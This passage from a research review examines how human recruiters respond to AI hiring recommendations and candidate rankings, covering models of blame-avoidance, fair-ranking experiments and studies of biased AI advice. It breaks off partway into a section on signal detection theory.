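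Their decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky action. In hiring, rejecting a candidate is the safe action and advancing one is risky, because the candidate may turn out to be unsuitable. Let c₁ be the cost of rejecting a suitable candidate and c₂ the cost of advancing an unsuitable one. A recruiter who only wants to keep these costs down advances a candidate when the probability that they are unsuitable is at most

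c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Now suppose the tool recommends rejection. If the recruiter advances the candidate anyway and it goes badly, the recruiter suffers an extra cost Δ, such as having to explain the decision to a manager. The limit falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

With all three penalties equal to 1, the risk above which the recruiter rejects a candidate falls from 50% to 33%. A recruiter who reads the file and the recommendation and estimates the risk at 40% would advance the candidate if only the outcome mattered, but rejects them to avoid blame. Training the recruiter to estimate risk better would not help, because the rejection does not come from a wrong estimate.

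McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such a cost. The first is institutional. A manager can explain a disappointing hire more easily if every indicator was positive than if the software had advised against the person. Rejecting a good applicant is less risky because the mistake usually stays hidden. The second is loss aversion, the dislike of giving something up, which may also make people keep a default. If people judge outcomes against what the recommendation would have produced, and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, then Δ equals c₂, as in the example.

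In the model, as Δ rises, recruiters follow the recommendation more often, and the employer's results get worse because the recruiter's own information has less influence on the decision. Any recommendation is worse than none when the penalty for overruling it is very large and the tool has much less information than the recruiter. If people used recommendations only as information, receiving one could never make them worse off.

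### When to recommend and when to stay silent

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that because recruiters overreact to one kind of recommendation, the tool should give it less often. They prove this for small values of Δ under some regularity conditions. The best advice therefore differs from the decision the software would make on its own. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, starts from the same observation that the best recommendation changes when people follow only some of the software's recommendations. They note that most recommendation software is designed on the assumption that people will follow its recommendations perfectly.

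A tool can also give no advice on uncertain cases. One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples can be used to compare these designs. The recruiter and the tool each have a separate risk number for the candidate, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the candidate is unsuitable if the two numbers total 1 or more. Neither has access to the other's number. The error rates in the table are new calculations based on this example, and they give equal weight to both kinds of mistake. The last column is for an extreme recruiter who never dares to overrule a rejection but treats other advice sensibly.

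| What the tool does | Errors if advice is only information | Errors if the recruiter never overrules a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 25% | 25% |
| Recommends rejecting the riskier half, advancing the rest | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Recommends rejecting or advancing, with the best cut-off for that recruiter | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Can also stay silent, with the best cut-offs for that recruiter | 8.3% | 10% |

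For the fearful recruiter, the best two-way tool recommends rejecting only the riskiest third of candidates. When the tool can also stay silent, it recommends rejecting the riskiest fifth and advancing the safest two-fifths, and leaves the middle two-fifths to the recruiter. The silent option helps both recruiters because three possible messages carry more information than two. It helps the fearful one more (6.7 points compared with 4.2) because it also lets them use what they know about the borderline candidates.

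Many hiring tools show a score instead of a recommendation, and a recruiter may read a low score as advice to reject. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding borderline scores can improve decisions in this case, even though it removes information. They also conclude that a tool that already shows its score should not add an explicit recommendation, since this adds no information and only discourages disagreement. That is an argument against putting a "Low" label beside a score of 38, if recruiters treat the label as an instruction.

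The benefit of withholding a recommendation depends on how people interpret its absence. In these examples, the recruiter understands that a missing recommendation means a borderline case. The focus group participant in the test of Nair and colleagues' uncertainty display feared that a blank would be taken as a bad sign. A recruiter who interpreted it that way would bring the same bias to the cases the tool was meant to leave open.

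McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty for every departure from the recommendation, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. One example is a compulsory form for each override. A recruiter who minds filling in the form more than losing a suitable candidate will follow a recommendation to reject someone they are certain is suitable.

Some reluctance to overrule the tool can still be useful. The results above assume that the recruiter and the employer weigh the two mistakes in the same way. If a recruiter instead cares too little about missing good candidates, reluctance to overrule a recommendation to advance someone may bring the recruiter's decisions closer to what the employer wants.

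### How much depends on the assumptions

Donahue and colleagues count choosing the second-best option as a complete failure, but recruiters usually shortlist several people, and the top two candidates may be almost equally good. Giving credit for the second-best candidate does not change the order of the results in the three-candidate example. If B is worth half as much as A and C is worth nothing, the independent team scores 81.5% of the maximum, the algorithm alone 78.8% and the fully anchored team 71.0%. If B is as good as A, the scores are 93.8%, 91.0% and 86.8%. The independent team's lead over the algorithm alone stays just under three points, while the anchored team's shortfall against the algorithm shrinks from about 11 points when B counts for nothing to about 4 when B is as good as A. The theorems cover only a single pick, so they do not show what happens when a recruiter shortlists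 five people out of fifty.

The assumption that the person has no access to candidates outside the list matters more for hiring. In the example, A is missing from the screen 9% of the time. In the mathematical model, these absences are random and could affect any candidate. A real ranking model may repeatedly undervalue the same people, such as those with career breaks, and so keep leaving them off its lists.

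Theorem 1 also does not justify hiding candidates. In the model, showing all three reduces the success rate to 66.5%, but only because the person then gets no help from the algorithm. A recruiter who sees all three, with the algorithm's last choice marked, could make the same picks as before and also pick A when the algorithm ranked A last. A short list provides information and saves reading time, and an interface can do both without hiding anyone.

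Finally, the person's accuracy in the model stays fixed, regardless of the list's length or what the algorithm has already done. Real recruiters might study each file more closely when they have only two to read, and if that raised their φ from 1 to 1.3, the team in the example would reach 74.3%. They might also read less carefully because the algorithm has already ranked the candidates. If their accuracy fell from 66.5% to below about 62.4%, the team would do worse than if they accepted the top name, even with no anchoring.

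McLaughlin and Spiess likewise take the recruiter's private information as given. They mention work by Boyaci and colleagues on rational inattention, the idea that people ration their attention because using it takes effort. A recruiter who does this may stop looking for evidence once they see a recommendation, and would then have no evidence of their own to weigh against it, even if overruling the tool carried no penalty.

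## Experiments that change the order of a candidate list

The mathematical models have to assume how strongly a list's order influences the person choosing from it. Researchers can measure that influence by showing people the same candidates in different orders. Some of this work tests fair ranking, which reorders a list to place more members of a disadvantaged group near the top. Fair ranking changes only the interface, not the applications, so it can help a candidate only if people respond to the new order.

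### An early success for fair ranking

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, recruited 1,079 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants acted as employers on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers. Each list had ten candidates, three women and seven men, and participants chose their top four. The researchers used three kinds of job and assigned each participant to one of three orders: TaskRabbit's own ranking, a random order, or the output of Det-Greedy, a fair-ranking algorithm from LinkedIn.

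Det-Greedy fills a list from the top. Whenever a group is about to fall below its target share of the places filled so far, the algorithm gives the next place to that group's highest-scoring remaining member. If the target for women were 30%, their share of the pool, at least one woman would have to appear in the first four places and at least two in the first seven.

Fair ranking improved the women's outcomes overall, but the size of the improvement depended on the job and the candidates' profiles. Some participants also applied their own ideas of fairness when choosing.

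Nobody can say which four of the ten freelancers should have been hired, so the experiment shows who gained from a change of order, not whether participants chose well. Following TaskRabbit's ranking could have been reasonable if it reflected how well people had done earlier jobs, but participants had no such reason to follow a random order.

A more recent experiment found that improving the order of candidates often doesn't correct much of a shortlist's imbalance by itself. The earlier results were encouraging for employers with unbalanced shortlists because they suggested that it would.

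### Ten jobs and three orders

In a crowdsourced experiment published online in December 2025, Fabris and colleagues had 142 people in Europe shortlist candidates for ten jobs each. The participants came from Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay, and may never have recruited anyone.

The task varied in four ways, which made 16 versions, and each participant stayed with one version throughout. Participants saw either 10 or 20 candidates per job and had to shortlist either one or three. Some saw full profiles straight away, while others saw a summary and had to click for earlier jobs and degrees. Half also read that an AI had selected these candidates as the best of 100 applicants.

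The researchers wrote 20 profiles for each job. For five jobs, such as driver and warehouse specialist, they gave all 20 candidates the same target fitness, because most applicants for such jobs meet the requirements. For the other five, such as paediatric nurse and frontend developer, they wrote eight strong profiles, four middling ones and eight weak ones. European and non-European candidates were equally common among the strong and the weak.

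Names indicated whether a candidate was European. Half of the non-European candidates had otherwise ordinary European careers. The other half were recent migrants who had worked and studied abroad. They described their experience in less common terms, such as "line operator" instead of "factory operative".

Other online workers then rated each candidate's fitness from 1 to 5 without seeing names, employers or universities. The researchers used the average ratings to produce three orders:

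- The fitness order ran from the highest rating to the lowest.
- The discriminatory order favoured Europeans. The researchers sorted Europeans and non-Europeans separately by fitness, then filled each place from the European list with a probability of 80%.
- The positive-action order used the same method with a probability of 20%, so it favoured non-Europeans.

Each participant saw all three orders over the course of the ten jobs.

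### How far down the list people chose

Fabris and colleagues measured position bias mainly by the share of shortlisted candidates who came from the bottom half of the list. If people chose at random, this share would be 50%. It was well below that in every version of the task.

| What varied | Stronger preference for the top | Weaker preference for the top | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' fitness | Varied: 18% | Similar: 31% | 13 points |
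| Profile details | Behind a click: 22% | Shown at once: 27% | 5 points |
| Candidates on the list | 20: 23% | 10: 26% | 3 points |
| Places on the shortlist | 1: 23% | 3: 26% | 3 points |
| Mention of AI | Yes: 24% | No: 25% | 1 point |

The differences for fitness and profile details were clearly statistically significant. Those for list length and shortlist length were not quite significant on this measure (p = 0.06 and 0.07), but were significant when the researchers compared the average rank of the chosen candidates. Mentioning AI had no significant effect on either measure.

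The 13-point difference is the largest, but much of it may reflect good judgement. On a 20-candidate list sorted by fitness, all eight strong candidates are in the top half, so a perfect recruiter would choose nobody from the bottom half. The 31% figure is better evidence of position bias, because those candidates had the same target fitness, yet the top half got 69% of the shortlist places. Some of this gap could come from small differences in the profiles that both the raters and the participants noticed.

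The effect of hiding details behind a click is easier to interpret because the candidates and their orders were the same. The researchers had expected the opposite result, since full profiles make the page longer and push the last candidates further down. Apparently, having to click discouraged people more than having to scroll. This fits Ursu's hotel experiment, where position affected clicks but not bookings after a click.

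The lack of an AI effect does not show that people treat an AI's ranking like any other list, because participants read that an AI had selected the candidates, not that it had sorted them. People may also expect any list of applicants to start with the best, as several recruiters interviewed by Fabris and colleagues did.

Following the order was usually a reasonable strategy in this experiment. The jobs with similar candidates had no correct answer. The other jobs had four strong candidates in each group, and each group stayed in order of fitness even when the researchers favoured one group over the other. If the ratings matched the design, strong candidates therefore filled the first four places on a 20-candidate list under all three orders, and a participant who shortlisted the top three without reading anything would have done well.

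The experiment can therefore show how order moves opportunities between comparable candidates, but not whether people would notice an unsuitable candidate at the top.

### Equal visibility without equal shortlisting

Designers of fair rankings usually aim for equal exposure, meaning that each group gets its share of the attention that a list attracts. Fabris and colleagues calculated the difference in exposure as

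(E_EU − E_non-EU) / (E_EU + E_non-EU),

where E is the total attention that a group's places would receive if attention fell by a constant proportion from each place to the next. A value of zero means equal exposure, and a positive value means that European candidates get more.

If attention halves with each place, four candidates get 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With Europeans first and last, their combined exposure is 1.125, and the two non-Europeans' is 0.75. The difference of 0.375, divided by the total exposure of 1.875, is 0.2 in the Europeans' favour. This calculation uses only the order of the list, so it predicts attention instead of measuring where participants looked.

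To compare outcomes, the researchers used the probability P that a candidate from each group reached the shortlist:

(P_EU − P_non-EU) / (the larger of the two).

Under the fitness order, the value was 0.12, meaning that non-European candidates had a 12% lower chance than European ones, even though the two groups had almost equal exposure. Europeans took about 54% of the shortlist places and non-Europeans about 46%.

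Under the discriminatory order, the disadvantage grew to 22%. The positive-action order gave non-Europeans as large an exposure advantage as the discriminatory order had given Europeans, but this only brought their chances nearly level, leaving a gap of 1%.

This is possible because a candidate has to pass two steps:

chance of being shortlisted = chance of being noticed × chance of being chosen once noticed.

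Suppose participants notice 60% of the candidates in each group, but choose 30% of the Europeans they notice and 20% of the non-Europeans they notice. A European candidate then has an 18% chance of reaching the shortlist, and a non-European candidate has a 12% chance. A fair ranking can equalise how often participants notice candidates from each group without changing how often they choose the ones they notice.

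The disadvantage in the experiment fell almost entirely on recent migrants, who had a 12% chance of reaching the shortlist. Europeans had a 17% chance, and non-European candidates with European careers had an 18% chance. A foreign name alone therefore made no visible difference among these participants. Averaging the results for all non-European candidates would have hidden this.

Part of the migrants' disadvantage probably came from the wording of their profiles. Raters who couldn't see names or organisations gave them an average of 3.04, compared with 3.28 for the other non-European candidates, although the researchers had designed the two groups to be equally fit. Participants may also have been wary of unfamiliar employers and universities. The migrants' profiles differed in both wording and organisations, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations, but moving a migrant's profile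 up the list would address neither problem.

### Why the order helped one group more than the other

Fabris and colleagues also grouped the combinations of job and task design by whether position bias was strong or weak. Where it was strong, non-European candidates' chance was 41% lower than Europeans' under the discriminatory order, 19% lower under the fitness order and 2% lower under the positive-action order. Where it was weak, the gap was 4% under the discriminatory order and zero under the positive-action order.

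The paper seems to swap the definitions of the two categories, since it equates strong position bias with choosing from further down the list. The labels on the results are more plausible, because order should have little effect on people who choose from the whole list.

Where position bias was strong, there seems to have been a standing disadvantage of about 20 percentage points, which the discriminatory order roughly doubled and the positive-action order roughly cancelled. Where position bias was weak, the standing disadvantage almost disappeared too, so something about those settings seems to have reduced both.

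Fabris and colleagues suggest that the link is attention discrimination, in which people use quick cues to decide which applications to read closely. These cues include a low place on the list and an unfamiliar employer. A participant who has to click through 20 profiles to fill one place may skip profiles with either cue. If the profiles are already open and there are three places to fill, the same participant has more reason to consider someone from an unfamiliar employer.

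This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to strong or weak position bias. They sorted the settings afterwards, partly by job. Participants may also have had more doubts about foreign qualifications for the specialist jobs, where position bias was stronger. That could produce a similar pattern even if everyone read every profile.

### What fair ranking can change

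Fair ranking uses position bias without reducing it. Moving a group up the list can greatly change who gets shortlisted if recruiters rarely look beyond the top, but will hardly affect it if they choose from all parts of the list. Recruiters who rarely look beyond the top are still relying on the order after the change.

In this experiment, showing full profiles raised the share of choices from the bottom half of the list by 5 percentage points, and asking for longer shortlists raised it by 3. An employer who wants recruiters to judge independently therefore has more reason to do both, though most of the preference for candidates at the top remained.

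Like Sühr and colleagues, Fabris and colleagues found that moving a disadvantaged group up the list helped its members. Their experiment also showed that the gain in visibility is a poor guide to the gain in shortlist places, so an employer has to check the actual shortlists.

The effect sizes are hard to compare because participants in the TaskRabbit experiment chose four out of ten candidates, whereas those in the newer experiment chose at most three out of ten and sometimes one out of twenty. Fabris and colleagues also used extreme orders. Most fair-ranking algorithms try to preserve more of the original order, so they might help less in a similar setting.

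Equal shortlisting rates can also hide unfairness between individuals. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, simulated a recruiter who takes the first k candidates who seem good enough, instead of reading everyone and taking the best k. The recruiter's judgements were also inconsistent over time, as a person's might be. In the simulation, similar candidates could get different results because of their places in the reading order, even when groups did equally well overall.

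For example, suppose a recruiter needs three warehouse workers, finds the third at rank 9 and stops reading. The recruiter never sees a fourth, equally suitable applicant at rank 17. If both groups are spread evenly through the list, their shortlisting rates may match, but the recruiter still won't see the applicant at rank 17. The simulation cannot show how often real recruiters stop reading once they have enough suitable applicants.

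A fair ranking can also mislead a recruiter who believes the list is sorted by fitness alone. In the positive-action order, a European candidate in eighth place could have had a higher rating than a non-European candidate in fourth. Recruiters can allow for this only if they know how the software produced the order.

### A ranking with known mistakes

In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) put deliberate mistakes into a ranking, so their experiment had something close to a correct answer. The 93 participants were mostly psychology students, their average age was 23, and only a few had any training or experience in human resources. Each had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five of ten applicants for a job as head of marketing, then did the same for a job as manager of a psychosocial facility.

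The participants used a clickable dashboard and believed that an AI had analysed the applicants. The opening screen showed the ranking, a measure of each applicant's fit and some keywords from the CV. A second level covered education, abilities and personality in more detail, and a third contained the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. For each job, the researchers ranked two applicants too high and one too low. Participants needed information from at least the second level to spot these errors.

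In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant opened no details, and all 31 contained errors. The errors are not surprising, given how the researchers had built the dashboard. But these selections show that some participants were willing to choose five applicants for a senior job from an overview alone, even though the task was short and they had nothing else to do.

The other participants gave the top of the list more attention. In the first task, 36 of the 75 people who opened any details opened those of the top-ranked applicant most often. If they had spread their attention evenly, the number would have been seven or eight, leaving ties aside. In the second task, the number fell to 20. The applicants ranked eighth to tenth got less attention in both tasks.

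Malin and colleagues interpret this as status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing or pre-selected option, which here was the AI's ranking. However, all participants saw the applicants in ranked order, so there is no unranked group to compare them with. The top applicants also had the best displayed fit, and the ranking was right about seven of the ten. It was therefore reasonable to look at the top applicants first, but not to accept the ranking's mistakes once the details contradicted them.

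The amount of attention also does not show whether someone has deferred to the ranking. A participant who suspects that the top applicant is overrated might open that person's details several times to check. Nor is an even spread of attention necessarily best, since for someone choosing five out of ten, the most useful checks are probably near the border between fifth and sixth place.

Even so, participants who spread their attention more evenly across the applicants made better selections. The researchers scored each selection by the share of chosen applicants who should have been chosen, so one wrong choice among five gave a score of 0.8. Participants with more even attention also opened more second-level pages, and this extra searching accounted for about 28% of the link between even attention and better selections. Fifty more page views were associated with a score about 0.05 higher,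 a quarter of the difference that one wrong choice among five makes.

Reading the chatbot conversations made no clear difference. Extra information does not always help, especially when people have ten minutes to compare ten applicants.

Participants who searched more made better choices, but making people open more pages might not improve their decisions. Participants decided how much to read, and those who read more may also have been more motivated or better at judging applicants. Search behaviour and the other measured factors together explained only about 16% of the variation in scores.

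Malin and colleagues did randomise the instructions. Some participants read a warning that the system could make mistakes, and others read that they were responsible for their decision and would have to justify it. They report that neither message changed the relationship between even attention and selection quality. But in their regression, the warning was associated with about 14 more second-level page views and a score 0.054 higher than in the group with basic instructions. The regression excludes selections made without opening any details, so it can't show whether the warning persuaded people to open details at all. The message about responsibility had no clear effect on either measure.

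They recommend presenting applicants without a ranking or in random order, but tested neither. Random order would stop the same applicants from always benefiting from being at the top. It would also discard the information in the ranking, which in these tasks was right about most of the applicants.

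## Experiments that attach an AI recommendation to candidates

A candidate's place in a list is an indirect form of advice. Many tools also put a tick, label or score beside each name, so the recruiter sees the advice wherever the candidate appears. Researchers have tested this kind of advice in experiments that did not focus on list order, often biasing the recommendations for or against one group. In some of these experiments people reproduced the bias almost exactly, while in others they mostly decided for themselves.

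### Ticks and crosses beside matched CVs

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the US screen CVs for 16 jobs. Eight of the jobs were well paid and high status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight were low status, such as housekeeper and usher.

In each scenario, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The CVs signalled race through names and details such as a post in an Asian student association. The fifth candidate's CV was written for a different job, so anyone who chose him was probably not paying attention.

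The AI was simulated, and the researchers decided which candidates it recommended. A green tick marked each recommended candidate and a red cross marked the others. Participants completed one scenario without advice, then three with advice in random order. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each of the two groups. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured either White candidates or the other group, in each case about as often as real language models had favoured White candidates in the researchers' own tests.

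Four suitable candidates competed for three places, so any participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose two White candidates, based on 1,526 scenarios.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
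| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

The difference between no advice and neutral advice was not statistically significant for either kind of job. When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices closely tracked it. For high-status jobs, when the simulated AI was biased towards White candidates, it favoured them about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

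### People who called the advice poor

After the task, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. Even those who rated the quality as poor responded to the recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose two White candidates than without recommendations.

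Among people who said the advice had not been important, severe bias that matched common stereotypes, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status jobs, changed choices by only 4 points on average. Severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49.3 points.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias is easier to spot when it fits a stereotype, as when a tool recommends only White managers, than when it goes against one, as when a tool rejects every White manager. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants gave a single rating for all the advice they had seen, so some may have rated it poor only because of the severe scenario. Still, these participants were poor judges of what had influenced them, like the surgeons who hadn't noticed their software's new default.

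Before screening CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with words about status. They chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13 points more often than other participants, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This difference is an average across every kind of advice, including no advice, so it does not show that the test made people more resistant to the AI.

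### What the 90% figure means

Wilson and colleagues found their participants on Prolific and did not select them for recruitment experience. About 39% reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people. Norton (2026) therefore went well beyond the experiment by attributing the result to recruiters in the press article *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

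The figure is also a predicted probability, and it applies to the most extreme advice and high-status jobs. Under moderate bias, the equivalent figure was about 75%. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, was more careful in its announcement, giving "around 90%" only for severe bias.

The 90% figure is how often the suitable candidate participants left out was one the AI had also rejected. It is not the share of recommendations they accepted. The severely biased AI recommended two people and participants had to choose three, so everyone who avoided the unqualified candidate advanced at least one person the AI had marked with a red cross.

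Participants would have made about half of these choices without any advice. Suppose the advice decides a share s of the choices, and people make the rest as they would have without it. Then, for severe bias towards White candidates,

s + (1 − s) × 0.493 = 0.904,

which gives s ≈ 0.81. The result for severe bias against White candidates gives the same answer. On this rough calculation, the advice settled about four choices in five, which is still a very large effect.

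The estimate may be slightly high because Wilson and colleagues excluded the 345 of 2,300 scenarios (15%) in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate. Someone clicking at random would choose him 60% of the time, but someone who copied two recommendations and then clicked at random would choose him only a third of the time. The exclusions therefore removed a larger share of the careless people who ignored the advice than of those who copied it.

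Norton also writes that the advice changed what participants thought a qualified candidate looked like. But the researchers recorded whom participants chose, not how qualified they thought each person was, so participants may instead have used the ticks to settle a close choice.

### Advice as a tie-breaker

To make the choice close, the researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each job, asked online workers to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. Each history got only about five ratings, so some differences in quality may have remained. The matching makes it easier to attribute racial differences in the choices to the advice. But participants then had to drop one of four good candidates, and they had little besides a red cross to help them decide which.

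Following the advice here doesn't show that someone has stopped judging independently, because the evidence hardly ever contradicted the advice. The one clearly unsuitable candidate always had a red cross, so his CV and the advice agreed.

A simple calculation shows how much the matching could matter. Suppose a person's comparison of two candidates varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. Let a be the pull of the advice and q the amount by which the candidate with the red cross has the better CV, both measured in standard deviations of that variation. The chance of following the advice is

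P = Φ(a − q),

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. With equal CVs, q = 0, and a pull of 1.3 is enough to produce 90% agreement. If the candidate with the red cross were better by 2, the same pull would produce 24% agreement. Without advice, people would choose the weaker candidate only about 2% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since the pull itself might weaken when the advice looks wrong. But they show that someone who follows the advice in nearly every tie could still reject most bad recommendations, while making far more mistakes than they would alone.

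The tie-breaker objection is about independence, and the bias can still do harm. If many employers use the same tool to settle close calls, the same group loses each time, even though no single choice looks unreasonable. Close calls are probably common when hundreds of people apply for one job.

The scenario without advice always came first, so participants were more practised, or more tired, by the time they saw any advice. This can't explain much of the result, because the neutral scenario also came later, in random order with the biased ones, and using it as the baseline barely changes the effect. For high-status jobs, severely biased advice made a difference of 41.6 points compared with neutral advice and 41.1 points compared with no advice.

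### Scores that people could correct

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 German-speaking participants eight applicants for each of two technology jobs. Each applicant had a photo, a few qualifications and a score from the software on a slider, which participants could move to correct the score. Nearly half the participants were students, and most had no experience in human resources.

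The qualifications came in matched pairs. In the unbiased version, equally qualified applicants had almost identical scores. In the biased version, applicants with Turkish names scored 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection of two.

Participants changed the scores more in the biased version, so they resisted to some extent. The effect was small, and the bias accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much people changed the scores. The measure also adds up changes in both directions across all eight applicants, so a higher total does not by itself show that participants restored the points the Turkish applicants had lost.

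When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of the participants who had seen the biased scores had not noticed the bias. A person can correct an odd-looking score without seeing a pattern, especially with only two Turkish applicants per job. Participants with more negative attitudes towards Turkish people were more likely to miss the bias. Those who made more corrections were more likely to notice it. Correcting scores may have helped them notice the bias, because it requires comparing applicants, or noticing the bias may have given them a reason to correct the scores.

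### Professionals who went their own way

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment and paid them according to how well they chose (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. In the hiring version, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the lending version, they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how applicants would do. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality alongside age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

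Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Those with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The instructions warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose did more sums or paid back more money.

Participants made little use of the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for the public, correctly reports this last result but omits how little participants used either AI's advice.

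Most of them would have earned significantly more if they had always followed the AI, and the groups with an AI earned no more than the group without one. However, the researchers had trained the models on these same applicants, so the advice may have been better than it would be for new applicants.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women when other characteristics were equal. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared. With the generic AI, they favoured men, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. A weak influence can change a group's chances if it is always in the same direction, even when people depart from the advice almost as often as they follow it.

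Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low uptake to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. But nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a human expert, so the professionals may have been reluctant to take advice from anyone. In follow-up interviews, some said they could judge individual cases better than the AI and doubted it could rate an interview.

The researchers also conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it favoured the same kinds of candidates they did. This could be a coincidence, because someone who prefers men will often agree with an AI that favours men, even while ignoring its advice. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, which suggests that the advice neither strengthened nor replaced those preferences.

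### A score that moved ratings without being copied

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) used a real vacancy for a web developer and scores from a commercial AI tool. About 500 people from the US technology industry, most with experience of hiring decisions, each rated four applicants from 0 to 100 after reading each applicant's interview answers and a short profile. They knew their ratings would help decide who got the job. One group saw the applicants' first names, another saw the names and the AI's scores, and a third saw neither.

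The AI's scores averaged 31, while evaluators who saw only names gave an average of 73. Those who also saw the scores gave an average of 56. They had moved about 40% of the way towards the AI:

(73.1 − 56.3) / (73.1 − 31.3) ≈ 0.40.

Yet only 8% of their ratings were within five points of the AI's score. The averages show that the score affected these evaluators a great deal, even though they would look independent if judged by how often they copied it. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible guess that the tool marked applicants on a stricter scale. In that case, the lower ratings wouldn't necessarily reflect a lower opinion of anyone.

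The AI score also affected how evaluators rated women. When they saw names but no AI score, they rated women 2.9 points lower than men. The gap disappeared when names were hidden, which suggests that gender caused it. The AI scored men and women about equally, and evaluators who saw its scores rated women only 1.1 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI's scores closed the gender gap in ratings, but the difference between the gap with scores and the gap without them was not significant on average (p = 0.22). It was significant among the highest ratings (p = 0.02). The gap also clearly shrank among evaluators who believed that men were better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the scores and 0.6 points lower with them.

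### Why some people copy the bias and others resist it

Earlier studies also conflict on whether people amplify or reduce AI bias, according to Wilson and colleagues, who cite four, including a 2022 study by Peng and colleagues.

Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure influence. When people must choose between matched candidates, a modest influence can produce near-unanimous agreement with the AI. When they rate candidates from 0 to 100, the same influence might move each rating only part of the way towards the AI's score, so hardly any would match it exactly. If Avery and colleagues had made their evaluators choose between two equally good developers with different AI scores, the evaluators might have appeared to follow the AI much more closely.

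Participants also had different reasons to disagree with the AI. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stated which characteristics mattered to them before they saw any applicants, then chose between people who differed on those characteristics. Someone who has just said that education is very important has a reason to overrule an AI that prefers the less educated applicant. In the German experiment, participants could see two applicants with almost the same career but different scores. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw four similar CVs, with the AI's recommendation shown only as a tick or cross.

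Knowing about the bias seems to explain less. The Joint Research Centre's instructions described the generic AI as potentially discriminatory and the fair one as designed to avoid discrimination, but the professionals followed both equally. Other kinds of warning or explanation might work better.

Professional experience is another possible explanation, since Wilson and colleagues paid ordinary online participants a flat fee, while the Joint Research Centre paid professionals by results. But Avery and colleagues' evaluators also had hiring experience, and the AI's scores still lowered their average rating by 17 points. Evaluators who had hired web developers before gave ratings that differed more from the AI's scores than the others' did. Avery and colleagues had no independent test of the applicants' skills, so they could not tell whether those ratings were better.

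## Experiments with interfaces meant to protect independent judgement

Designers have proposed many ways to stop people accepting an AI's mistakes, such as hiding its answer for a while or printing a warning above it. These remedies can reduce agreement with the AI by helping people tell its good advice from its bad advice, or by making people harder to persuade, so that they reject more of both. Only the first is much use. If a tool is right three times in four, a remedy that makes people reject an extra 1% of its good advice must also make them reject an extra 3% of its bad advice to keep their decisions as accurate as before.

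### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Signal detection theory gives researchers a way to separate the two effects. In hiring, the "signal" would be a suitable candidate. Advancing someone suitable is a hit, and advancing someone unsuitable is a false alarm. With H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate,

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity measures how well a person tells suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The criterion measures how much evidence they want before they say yes, with positive values for strict judges and negative values for lenient ones.

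Suppose two recruiters screen a pool in which half the candidates are suitable.

| | Suitable candidates advanced | Unsuitable candidates advanced | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
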